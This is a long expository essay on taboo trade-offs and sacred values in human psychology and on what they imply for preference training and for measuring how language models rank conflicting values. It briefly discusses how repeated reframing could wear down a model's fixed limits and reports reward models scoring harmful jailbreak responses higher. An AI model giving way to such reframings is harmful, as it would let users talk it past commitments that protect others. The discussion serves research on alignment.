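| Market Pricing | How much of one thing another is worth | Payment of the restaurant's bill |

A trade-off feels taboo when someone uses the rules of one kind of relationship to value something that belongs to another. People usually react worst when someone brings market prices into a communal relationship, so offering to pay your mother for dinner would hurt her. The reverse, such as a shopkeeper treating a customer like family, can even seem nice.

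Taboo trade-offs offend people even when the comparison is easy. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a car pool in which a newcomer with a Mercedes offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because her car is more comfortable. People make that kind of calculation whenever they buy a car. It offends here because members of a car pool are expected to take equal turns, and she wants hers to count for more.

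In closer relationships, the comparison itself does damage. Fiske and Tetlock borrow a term from moral philosophy, *constitutive incommensurability*, for pairs of values in which weighing one against the other undermines the first. A daughter who calculates how much money would make up for her father's unhappiness has already failed him a little, even if she turns the money down.

They also argue that cultures differ in which of the four relationships they apply to what, and that no higher rule settles the matter. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a wife or a slave, but would have found it bizarre to ask the price of a millet field. If this is right, a model can't deduce which trades are taboo from general reasoning skill and has to learn this from particular people.

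### Five experiments on forbidden thoughts

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) predicted that people would defend sacred values with *moral outrage*, meaning anger, harsh judgments and a wish to punish. They also predicted *moral cleansing*, in which people reaffirm their values after merely thinking about a violation.

In the first study, 127 students from campus political groups judged five routine trades, such as buying a house, and nine that the law forbade or restricted, such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine trades and 4.48 for the forbidden or restricted ones. Libertarians barely minded either kind, while Marxists disliked even some of the routine trades.

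The students also said how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had first read the list of trades averaged 5.68, compared with 4.35 for liberals who answered before reading it. For conservatives the figures were 5.46 and 4.48. The order made no difference to libertarians or Marxists.

The hospital director comes from the next experiment, in which 228 people read one of eight versions of his story. He could spend $1,000,000 on a transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other hospital needs, or else he had one liver for Johnny and another boy. He decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. His choice mattered a great deal in the money version, but the time he took mattered as well:

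| Average outrage at the director | Child's life against money | One child's life against another's |
|---|---|---|
| He decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| He decided after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Readers saw long deliberation as a sign of respect when the director was choosing between two children, but as a sign of bad character when he was choosing between a child and the budget. In the second case, they judged him more harshly if he had agonised first, even when he saved Johnny. Reading that he had agonised over the money also made them more willing to help a campaign for organ donation.

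The cleansing results may have a simpler explanation, which is that a story about a costly transplant persuades readers that hospitals need help. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a feeling of contamination. They also measured what people said they would do, without requiring anyone to take part in the campaign.

Two experiments tested how people react to using risk statistics that correlate with race. In one, 199 students judged an insurance executive setting prices for six towns, three of which suffered at least ten times as much fire and burglary damage as the others. Some students were told that the risky towns were mostly Black. Of these, the students with liberal views on race favoured equal prices more strongly than any other group. They didn't dispute the figures, but thought it would be wrong to use them even if they were true. In the other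 experiment, 330 people set a price themselves, and some then learned about the racial mix. After learning this, liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Liberals who had used the figures also expressed more interest in attending a rally for racial equality, and even in helping to find a missing student.

In the last experiment, 225 students judged claims about how history could have gone differently. Some judged claims about the life of Jesus, such as the claim that he would have developed a different personality if Joseph had left Mary, and others judged the same reasoning about ordinary people. Christian fundamentalists objected only when the claims were about Jesus, and afterwards they planned to do more for religious causes.

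The insurance results suggest that people's values affect which details they consider relevant to a principled decision. An actuary who knows a town's fire risk would treat its racial mix as irrelevant, but it mattered to the liberal students because the higher prices would fall on people who had long suffered discrimination. A tester who treated a change in racial mix as only a change of wording would mark these students as inconsistent, even though they were applying a rule of their own.

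### Adding money to a peace deal

In experiments with people in real political conflicts, Scott Atran, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found that adding money to a peace deal could raise opposition to it. For someone who adds up costs and benefits, extra money could only improve the offer.

Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study about Iran's nuclear programme. Some participants considered an offer that combined a cut in American aid to Israel with a $40 billion payment to Iran, and the rest considered an offer without the payment. Participants who regarded the programme as sacred expressed less support and more anger when the deal included money. Earlier studies in Indonesia and among Israelis and Palestinians had found the same pattern. However, participants were predicting how the Iranian people would react, so their answers partly reflect their beliefs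 about other Iranians.

A single refusal doesn't show whether someone wants a higher price or is defending a sacred value. A tester can look for the difference by raising the offer. A seller who thinks the price is too low becomes friendlier as the offer rises, but someone defending a sacred value may become angrier.

### How firm the refusals are

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) describe values that people refuse to trade off as absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. Researchers often identify them by asking whether something harmful, such as cutting down an old forest, would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Anyone who says no benefit could be great enough holds a protected value on that issue.

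That answer makes little sense as a literal claim about worth. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues imagine a parent who gives a child's health infinite value. This parent ought to break into a closed drugstore for a thermometer just to check whether the child has a fever, which real parents don't do. A rule about actions, such as never selling a child, is easier to live with because a parent can always follow it and still meet other needs, such as sleep.

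People also make exceptions to many of these rules. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to think of counterexamples to their own absolutes, which weakened those absolutes somewhat. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade when someone presents it as routine or tragic. He told opponents of organ markets that sales would happen only where they saved lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. According to Iliev and colleagues, 40% of the opponents then changed their minds.

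Those people's change of mind could be a principled response to new facts, so it would be unfair to call them all inconsistent. They learned that the market would save lives and protect the poor, and a thoughtful opponent might well have objected because of concerns about those two things.

Some other experiments found inconsistencies that are harder to excuse. Sonya Sachdeva and Douglas Medin asked about the same harm in two logically equivalent ways. When they asked whether doing it once is *less wrong* than doing it twice, people with protected values took account of the amount in 38% of cases. When they asked whether doing it twice is *worse* than doing it once, the figure was 84%. Among people without protected values, it rose from 48% to 74%, so protected values seem to have increased the effect of wording.

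The format of a choice can matter in the same way. Daniel Bartels gave people a vaccination decision in which vaccinating would kill 480 children and doing nothing would let 600 die. When they judged each decision by itself, people with protected values tended to disapprove of the harmful action. When both decisions appeared on one page, participants strongly preferred the one in which fewer children would die. Bartels and Medin also found that people with protected values were more willing than others to sacrifice some fish species to save more, if the questions went through a series of possible losses. Baron and Ritov failed to replicate that last result online, so it deserves less weight.

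Sacred values seem to be more than a pose, though sceptics conclude otherwise. In an experiment by Iliev and Medin, people named the colour of printed words. Those who cared a lot about abortion were slower when the words concerned abortion, whichever side they took, and it would be odd to fake such a delay. Iliev and colleagues suggest that such people care intensely about both the act and its results, and that the question they are asked determines which one they attend to.

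Reframing may also matter in war. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that a taboo against a weapon can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm, and examines the case of the American general George Marshall.

### What a model would copy

Applying these findings to language models takes some inference, but two problems look fairly clear. First, a model that weighed everything would be a poor copy of these people even if it always reached the same decisions. Asked about Johnny, it might describe the advantages of better equipment and higher salaries, weigh them against a child's life, and choose the child, but readers were angry at the director who did something similar.

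The refusals also give a model little text to learn from. Hanselmann and Tanner found in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a distressing decision can be easy when it involves a value that someone treats as absolute. A person who finds the answer obvious may write two sentences, which would score 1 for integrative complexity. A developer who kept only complex answers would therefore discard the refusals and train the model entirely on trades that the writers were willing to consider.

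Keeping the refusals creates the other problem. If people refuse a trade under one wording and weigh it under another, a model that imitates them closely will do both. It may also learn that calling a taboo trade a tragic necessity makes it acceptable, since people argue that way. A model is more exposed to such arguments than a hospital director, who hears a few in a career, because someone who wants the model's help can try fifty descriptions in an afternoon.

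Another weakness of written answers is that they record what people say they value. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a community's actual choices may contradict its lofty declarations about sacred values. For example, a father may write that no amount of money is worth his child's safety and then buy a cheaper, less safe car. A model trained only on written answers would have no information about that purchase.

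A developer could ask each person about the same trade-off in several wordings, show them where their answers disagree, and ask what they want to stand by. This would probably remove some disagreements caused only by wording. It could also weaken good limits, because people may give in to a clever counterexample even when the limit is right.

The simple form of Libert and colleagues' ratio of net change to total movement is undefined for someone who refuses at every price, because both quantities are zero. A flat refusal therefore needs its own test, which would check whether the person still refuses larger bribes, and then whether their answer changes when another life is at stake on the other side of the trade-off.

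### Fixed limits combined with weighing

One way to avoid depending on people's unstable refusals is to write down a few things a model must never do and let it weigh everything else. The friend who would shut off the gas already reasons this way, ruling out any danger to the neighbours before considering what the father wants.

Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company relies on Claude's judgment for most decisions, but lists a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It wants Claude to keep to these even when Claude can't immediately answer an argument against them. This precaution makes sense if counterexamples and new descriptions weaken a model's absolute commitments as they weaken people's.

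The constraints limit only what Claude does, and don't require it to stop others from doing the same things. The story of Paul Jennings Hill, which Sloman tells in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, shows why this matters. Hill believed that abortion was murder, and he killed a doctor and the doctor's bodyguard. He treated protecting the unborn as a goal that could justify killing, and a rule against killing would have stopped him. Limits on a model's own actions also can't force it to break one limit to keep another, because it can satisfy all of them by refusing.

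*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues for a broader "non-negotiable floor" of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, a model could adapt to different people's language and conventions, and to a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values. The paper argues that developers shouldn't train models to share whatever values people have, because some human values produce failed states and misery.

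This floor is harder to keep absolute than a short list of forbidden acts. For example, lawfulness and honesty conflict if a government passes a law that requires officials to lie. Refusing to answer doesn't always help, since a model that refuses is not being competent. Somebody would have to weigh the commitments against each other, which the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

The position paper also addresses the objection that any floor reflects a particular culture. The psychological evidence gives this objection some support. Libertarians and Marxists on the same campuses disagreed about which sales were outrageous. Americans could once respectably pay a substitute to do their military service, but this became unacceptable between the Civil War and the First World War. A developer who fixed a list of forbidden trades in 1860 would have left this one out.

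Fixed limits on actions can also lead to avoidable deaths. Some people with protected values won't open a dam if doing so would wipe out two species of fish, even when leaving it shut would wipe out twenty. The vaccination case involves the same kind of choice, but with children's lives. Anthropic accepts that treating its constraints as uncrossable may sometimes be a mistake, but judges that the gain in reliability is worth that risk. This seems right for weapons of mass destruction, because good exceptions must be extremely rare and a bad one could be irreversible. The argument for fixed limits gets weaker as they extend further into ordinary life, where good exceptions are common and most errors can be corrected.

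### When moral value distorts a price

A model must distinguish moral worth from price before it can respect a taboo against pricing something. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models do this. The researchers wrote sentences about good and bad deeds, added varying numbers of grammatical errors, and asked for separate ratings of morality and grammar. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .05. The correlation was .58 for GPT-3.5 and .46 for the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to +10.

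In the economic version, each deed had an object of known price in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist or a clock near someone selling fake cancer medicine. When Qwen rated the objects alone, its ratings correlated .78 with their actual prices. When the objects appeared in sentences about the deeds, that correlation fell to .24, and Qwen's ratings correlated .73 with people's moral ratings of the deeds. This suggests that Qwen was largely rating the deeds, although it was supposed to rate the objects.

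Cho and colleagues then intervened inside the open models. They subtracted the average internal activity for morally bad sentences from that for good ones, which gave a direction $\hat d$ of length 1, and replaced each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\hat d\,(\hat d^{\top}x).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the part of the activation that lies along the moral direction, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. This kind of intervention corrected the distorted ratings, which is good evidence that the moral content was causing them.

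The study is only indirect evidence about taboo trade-offs, because the models rated things and never had to give one up for another. The confusion also wasn't universal. GPT-4o mini's economic ratings had no correlation with morality, and its grammar ratings, like those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were close to the human pattern. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. Cho and colleagues compared the models' economic ratings with shop prices rather than with people's ratings, and people might also undervalue a swindler's clock. The distortion ran in one direction, since an expensive object did not make a bad deed look better, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that a model might let money buy moral approval.

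Entanglement could still be mistaken for a sacred value. A model might refuse to sell a swindler's clock because of a scruple about profiting from his crimes, or because it misjudged the clock as worthless. A tester can distinguish these by also asking what the clock is worth. A model with a genuine sacred value should appraise the clock correctly and still refuse to sell it.

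## Formal models of what choices reveal about conflicting values

A tester can find out whether a model has misjudged a clock's value by asking it for the clock's price as well as whether it would sell the clock. Preference training rarely collects this second kind of answer. A grader compares two responses and marks the better one, and that mark is the model's only information about what the grader weighed. Researchers can use a formal model of choice to work out what the marks preserve and what they lose.

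### From choices to scores

Most developers who train on comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a judge is to prefer one response to the other:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If the advice to shut off the gas scores 2 and the remark that there is no easy answer scores 1, a judge should prefer the advice about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentage, and equal scores would give 50%.

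A *reward model*, usually a language model modified to output a single number, learns the scores from the judges' recorded choices. Training minimizes the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ across the pairs, which makes those choices as probable as possible under the model. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores.

Some graders rate how much better one response is than another, but according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most commonly keep only which response was preferred. The Llama 2 developers included the strength of the preference in the training loss, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

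In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could mark two clips as equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Discarding those pairs hardly matters for a robot learning a backflip, but with moral dilemmas they could be the ones where a person's own values conflict.

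### Torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si turn Tetlock's value pluralism model into mathematics. They define a decision rule as a complete specification of what to do in every case, and a priority as one ranking of all such rules, for example by how many people each rule saves. A person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. In a particular choice, each priority may supply evidence for one option or the other. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for the first option ($s^+$) and for the second ($s^-$), and keep the two totals apart. They then calculate

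$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-.$$

If $r$ falls below a threshold, too little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If $r$ is large enough but the gap $\kappa$ is a small fraction of $r$, the person is torn. Otherwise the person has a preference. The condition for being torn closely follows Tetlock's condition that both values must be important, and about equally so.

Suppose the daughter has evidence worth 3 for letting her father stay and 3 for moving him. (Flanigan and Si's scale stops at 1, but the units make no difference here.) She must also choose between two kettles for his flat, and has no evidence for either. The gap between the options is 0 in both decisions, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each option a 50% chance. The total evidence is 6 for the decision about her father and 0 for the kettles.

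Now one option in each pair improves by 0.5: a neighbour offers to look in on her father, and one of the kettles turns out to have a better handle. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will choose the improved option 62% of the time in both cases. Under Flanigan and Si's model, with a threshold of a quarter, she is still torn about her father, because 0.5 is only 8% of the 6.5 now at stake, but she buys the better kettle as long as a handle is important enough to notice.

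The example assumes that the learner sees only these choices, but further questions would recover some of the missing information. If she had to choose between two equally safe flats, one of which let her father come and go as he liked, her answer would show that his freedom matters to her. A similar question would show that his safety does too. A reward model trained on all of these answers could learn that both values count, but it still couldn't represent her being torn between them. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and no priority depends on what happens in other cases. In that special case, nobody is ever undecided, and any apparent wavering is noise in their choices.

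Real people appear to be undecided for more than one reason. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, giving each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. Sixty participants had to choose, and another 62 could ask for a coin flip instead, which they did in 275 of their 930 answers.

A coin flip apparently didn't just mean that the patients seemed equal. If it had, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should have reproduced the forced group's results. The more popular patients received 77% of the votes under that count, compared with 83% in the forced group. Ignoring the flips gave 89%, which didn't match either.

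The studies also found the reverse of the daughter's problem. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin preferred to do so. A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a wide gap in score from a difference that most people thought too small to decide the matter.

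In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations of indecision to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best fit for 29 people, the most for any simple explanation, was that the patients seemed too similar. For another 22, it was that both patients had strong claims. Flanigan and Si describe their idea of conflict as a hybrid of these two, so the study gives it some indirect support. But a small neural network fitted 30 people better than any of the simple explanations did, and 20 answers per person is little data for fitting a model.

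Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews that Vijay Keswani and colleagues had conducted for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Each participant talked through three kidney decisions. Eighteen went back and forth, hedged, corrected themselves or expressed discomfort at least once. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

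### What forcing an answer costs

Flanigan and Si ran simulations to measure the damage from forced answers. A program learned a simulated person's weights on five features by asking the person to choose between candidates. The program assumed that all answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated person followed it too, except when torn or indifferent. The table gives the value lost by relying on what the program learned, averaged over 40 sets of true weights.

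| What the person did when undecided | Loss in an average decision | Loss in the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the weightiest priority that favoured either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are percentages of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case losses are percentages of the largest possible difference. The averages are reassuring if most decisions are easy, but a developer interested in value conflicts cares about the hard ones. In 38 of the 40 runs for the person who fell back on one priority, the program gave that person's top priority more weight than it really had. So when a pluralist settles hard cases by falling back on a favourite value, the program can underestimate how much they care about the others.

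In other simulations, the person could report being undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used these reports reduced its total error in the weights (maximum 2) to below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a program that received forced answers generated exactly by the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.34 for one that discarded the undecided answers.

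Reports of indecision help because they show when two options are worth about the same to someone. If someone is torn between gaining two units of freedom and gaining one unit of safety, a unit of safety must be worth roughly twice as much to them as a unit of freedom. A forced answer shows only which option they picked, and noise may have determined even that. Asking people to distinguish being torn from not caring made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" option would probably be enough for estimating weights, though the distinction still matters for understanding what the indecision means.

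The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise, which is a generous assumption. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding. The participants who played drug regulators for Tetlock and Boettger readily put off a painful decision, and would probably have welcomed such an option. The program also chose its own questions, so the gains may be smaller with a fixed questionnaire. The idealised forced answers did better when the thresholds were so high that the simulated person was undecided about nearly everything.

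A more basic gap for a developer who wants to teach compromise is that the model describes a person who is torn, but not how that person might think the conflict through and settle it. Flanigan and Si use a weighted total to measure losses, and explicitly decline to claim that people most prefer the rule with the highest total. The friend who would shut off the gas reached a decision by finding a condition, and the mathematics doesn't include that step.

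### Priorities that single cases can't show

Flanigan and Si's other main result concerns priorities about a whole pattern of decisions. In a version of one of their examples, the daughter's father and another old man both need a carer, and one visit is available on Monday and one on Wednesday. She mainly wants neither man to go without, with a weight of 0.9, but also slightly favours her own family, with a weight of 0.1.

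A researcher asks her who should get the Monday visit. Fairness favours whichever man isn't getting the Wednesday visit. The researcher doesn't say who is getting Wednesday, so fairness favours neither man, and her small preference for family decides. The same thing happens when the researcher asks about Wednesday. A program that learns from her answers will infer that she cares only about family, and will give her father both visits. By her own weights, that plan is worth 0.1, while one visit each is worth 0.95.

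Flanigan and Si prove that asking more questions of this kind can't help. When a priority cancels exactly, people with very different weights on it give the same pattern of answers, apart from how noisy the answers are. When a priority doesn't quite cancel, the learner may mistake someone who thinks the father should get slightly more than half of the visits for someone who thinks he should get all of them. Such priorities can even produce circular choices, so someone whose answers are circular may still have a principle.

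The result depends on the daughter treating both possibilities for Wednesday even-handedly. If she assumed that the other man's family would look after him on Wednesday, her answer about Monday would reflect that. A researcher can avoid the problem by telling her who gets Wednesday, or by showing her complete schedules to compare. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words and using those statements to interpret their choices, though they haven't tested this on people.

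This is a reason to train on written reasoning as well as on comparisons. A person can easily write "They should get one visit each", and a model could learn from that sentence even though no single choice would reveal the preference behind it.

Consistency is also a priority of this kind. One of Flanigan and Si's examples is equal treatment, which requires a rule to decide two cases the same way when they differ only in something like the recipients' race. A principled trade-off has to meet a similar requirement for every irrelevant detail. But a grader who compares two replies to one question can't penalise either for contradicting what the model told someone else. A reward model may still happen to produce consistent decisions, but the grader's marks don't require consistency.

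### When a weighted sum passes over the compromise

Even if a developer knows which values are at stake, it isn't obvious how to combine them. Most people in the kidney interviews thought that giving each feature a weight described their own method well, but they could only say which features mattered more, not give precise weights.

A weighted sum also rules out some compromises whatever the weights are. Suppose leaving the father alone in his flat scores 10 for freedom and 0 for safety, moving him scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. Freedom has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$.

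| Option | Freedom, safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10, 0 | $10w$ | 0 |
| Move | 0, 10 | $10(1-w)$ | 0 |
| Compromise | 4, 4 | 4 | 16 |

One of the first two options always has a weighted sum of at least 5, so maximising the weighted sum never selects the compromise. Maximising the product of the two scores does. If the compromise scored 6 and 6 instead, it would also have the highest weighted sum whenever $w$ was between 0.4 and 0.6.

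On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the line joining the two extremes, and (6, 6) lies above it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states the general result that weighted sums can select only options on the outer boundary, called the convex hull. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies this criticism to language models trained on several rewards with fixed weights. Its method, which changes the weights during training, matched or beat fixed weights on every objective in fewer training steps.

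The limit also appears in practice. In experiments for *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learning program that used weighted sums had trouble finding solutions like (4, 4). Another version used the Chebyshev rule, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. It found more of these solutions, but missed some and lost others during learning. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a rule based on products could in theory reach such compromises, but also reports that non-linear rules have failed in practice.

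The example assumes that the scores measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them. Taking the square root of every score preserves all the rankings, but the extremes become about 3.2 and 0 and the compromise becomes 2 and 2, so equal weights now select the compromise. The product rule depends instead on where zero is. Adding 10 to every score gives the extremes a product of 200 and the compromise only 196.

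It also matters whether the developer cares about each case or about the average. Suppose a council left half of its confused pensioners in their flats and moved the other half. The average would be 5 for freedom and 5 for safety, which beats the compromise on both. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the related fact that if mixing strategies makes every intermediate average achievable, every efficient trade-off can be reached with some set of weights.

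But no individual pensioner would experience that average. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the similar example of a patient whose treatment has side effects and who cares about their own outcome, not the average across all patients.

A single score can still represent a compromise. The product is a single number too, and a reward model trained directly on people's choices can give the compromise the highest score if people prefer it. The restriction applies when a developer trains separate scores for, say, freedom and safety, and adds them with fixed weights.

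### When graders reward hedging

Training on average ratings can favour a hedge even when every grader prefers a response that commits to their own side. Suppose half of the graders think the father should stay and half think he should move. Each grader gives 1 to a response that commits to their side, 0 to one that commits to the other side, and 0.6 to one that mentions both sides and decides nothing. The hedge then averages 0.6, while each committed response averages 0.5.

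If the hedge scores only 0.3, the model does best by picking the side that more graders favour, however small the majority. If 51% favour staying, a response in favour of staying averages 0.51 and the opposite response averages 0.49. In general, hedging is the best response when its score is higher than the share of graders on the larger side. So a developer who penalises hedging may get a model that follows a tiny majority, which isn't a principled trade-off either.

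This assumes that graders give numerical scores and that training averages them. Training on comparisons works differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a grader's choice but isn't visible to the reward model, such as who the grader is. It proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is compared equally often.

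With comparisons, it no longer matters whether the hedge is worth 0.6 or 0.3, because each grader ranks it between the two committed responses either way. If 51% of graders want the father to stay, the response in favour of staying wins 51% of its comparisons, the hedge wins 50%, and the response in favour of moving wins 49%.

Adding one bad response changes the result. Suppose the data also contains a rambling answer that everyone ranks below the hedge but above the side they oppose. The hedge always beats the rambling answer, which raises the hedge's Borda count to two thirds. If 60% of graders want the father to stay, the response in favour of staying beats each of the other three by 60 to 40, but its Borda count is 0.6, so the hedge still comes first. The hedge wins until more than two thirds of the graders favour the same side. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists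 this among the known failures of preference training, which can reject an option that beats every other head to head.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when one reward model has to learn two values. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which people judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

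Their alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. When they judged responses by the low end of that range, one version ranked the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of pairs. It judged helpfulness almost as accurately as the ordinary combined model (66.2% against 68.2%).

This is a sensible defence against jailbreaks, but it could encourage hedging on moral questions. A committed answer about the father scores 0 with the graders who like it least, while the hedge scores 0.3 with everyone. A developer who judges responses by their worst likely score would therefore choose the hedge even in the version of the example where it has the lower average score.

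A principled compromise and a hedge may appeal to the same graders. If people on both sides give 0.6 to the advice about shutting off the gas and to the remark that there is no easy answer, training on those scores won't favor the advice. Graders could more easily tell a compromise from a hedge by seeing answers to several versions of the dilemma.

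## Measurements of how current models decide when values conflict

Unlike a grader who compares two replies, researchers who test a finished model can ask it the same question many times and in many versions. Since 2025 several groups have done this with models from the large developers. They use four main designs, each of which would turn the daughter's problem into a different test:

- A *questionnaire* asks how much independence matters, or whether it matters more than safety, without mentioning a father or a gas ring.
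- A *forced choice* describes the father's situation, offers two actions and makes the model pick one.
- An *open-ended scenario* lets the daughter describe her problem and the model reply however it likes. Another model then judges which value the reply favoured.
- *Scoring of the reasoning* ignores which action the model picks and checks what it wrote along the way, for example whether it considered the neighbours.

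### Stated priorities and actual choices

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the values that ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, express in a questionnaire with those they express in concrete conflicts. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Each of its 40 items describes a person, and the model rates how much it resembles that person. For the concrete conflicts, the researchers wrote three scenarios for each of 12 pairs of values that the theory treats as opposed. GPT-4o filled in the details and later rated how strongly each reply expressed a value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then adjusted the ratings to show the strength of each value relative to the model's other values.

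| Value | Average change from questionnaire to concrete conflict | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (the welfare of people close by) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatism. That may be right, but some of the gap between the questionnaire and the scenarios probably comes from the study's design. A model can endorse every value on a questionnaire, while a value's score in the scenarios depends partly on which values it competed with. A sincere person could show the same gap. Still, the result means that a developer can't use a questionnaire to find out how a model will choose.

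When asked to argue in a role, such as a security official or a civil rights activist, the same models readily shifted their priorities towards the values of that role. The expected order held for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. Arguing a side on request is a normal task, so this isn't a failure. When the prompt instead demanded an immediate, binding choice, all ten models gave security more weight. A daughter who writes in a panic might therefore get more cautious advice than one who writes calmly. However, the prompt also said that delay would be disastrous, which could be a good reason to favour security.

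Results also depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models using 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from *LitmusValues* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The models compared pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose between actions in the dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between its two rankings of the values was only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. Much of the apparent gap between the rankings therefore came from forcing the model to choose between values it did not firmly rank.

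When models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. "Depends" is a sensible answer to the general question of whether freedom matters more than safety, but in a dilemma that supplies the facts, it is unhelpful unless the model says what the decision depends on. Mahajan and colleagues recorded only the type of answer, so we can't tell how many of these models were basing it on a specific condition.

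Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) developed a pipeline called ConflictScope, which they describe in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, to measure choices in something closer to ordinary use. It works as follows:

1. The researcher supplies a list of values, such as a developer's principles for its models.
2. A language model writes scenarios in which two values from the list recommend different actions.
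3. A language model plays the user in each scenario and writes a message, to which the tested model replies freely.
4. A judge decides which of the two values the reply supports.
5. The results across many scenarios give a ranking of the values on the list.

Liu and colleagues also gave models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions. Compared with their multiple-choice answers, the models' free replies gave less priority to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy. Multiple-choice tests could therefore make a model look more protective than its users would find it.

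Liu and colleagues then told models which values to put first. According to Mahajan and colleagues, this improved the match with the intended ranking by about 23% for a list of three values but only about 4% for a list of six. In Mahajan and colleagues' own test, giving models their own stated ranking of 16 values rarely brought their choices closer to it, and made the match worse for every Claude model. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to follow one supreme value, that value came first in all 20 tests. Models seem much worse at keeping many values in order, which is closer to what a pluralist has to do, than at putting one value above everything.

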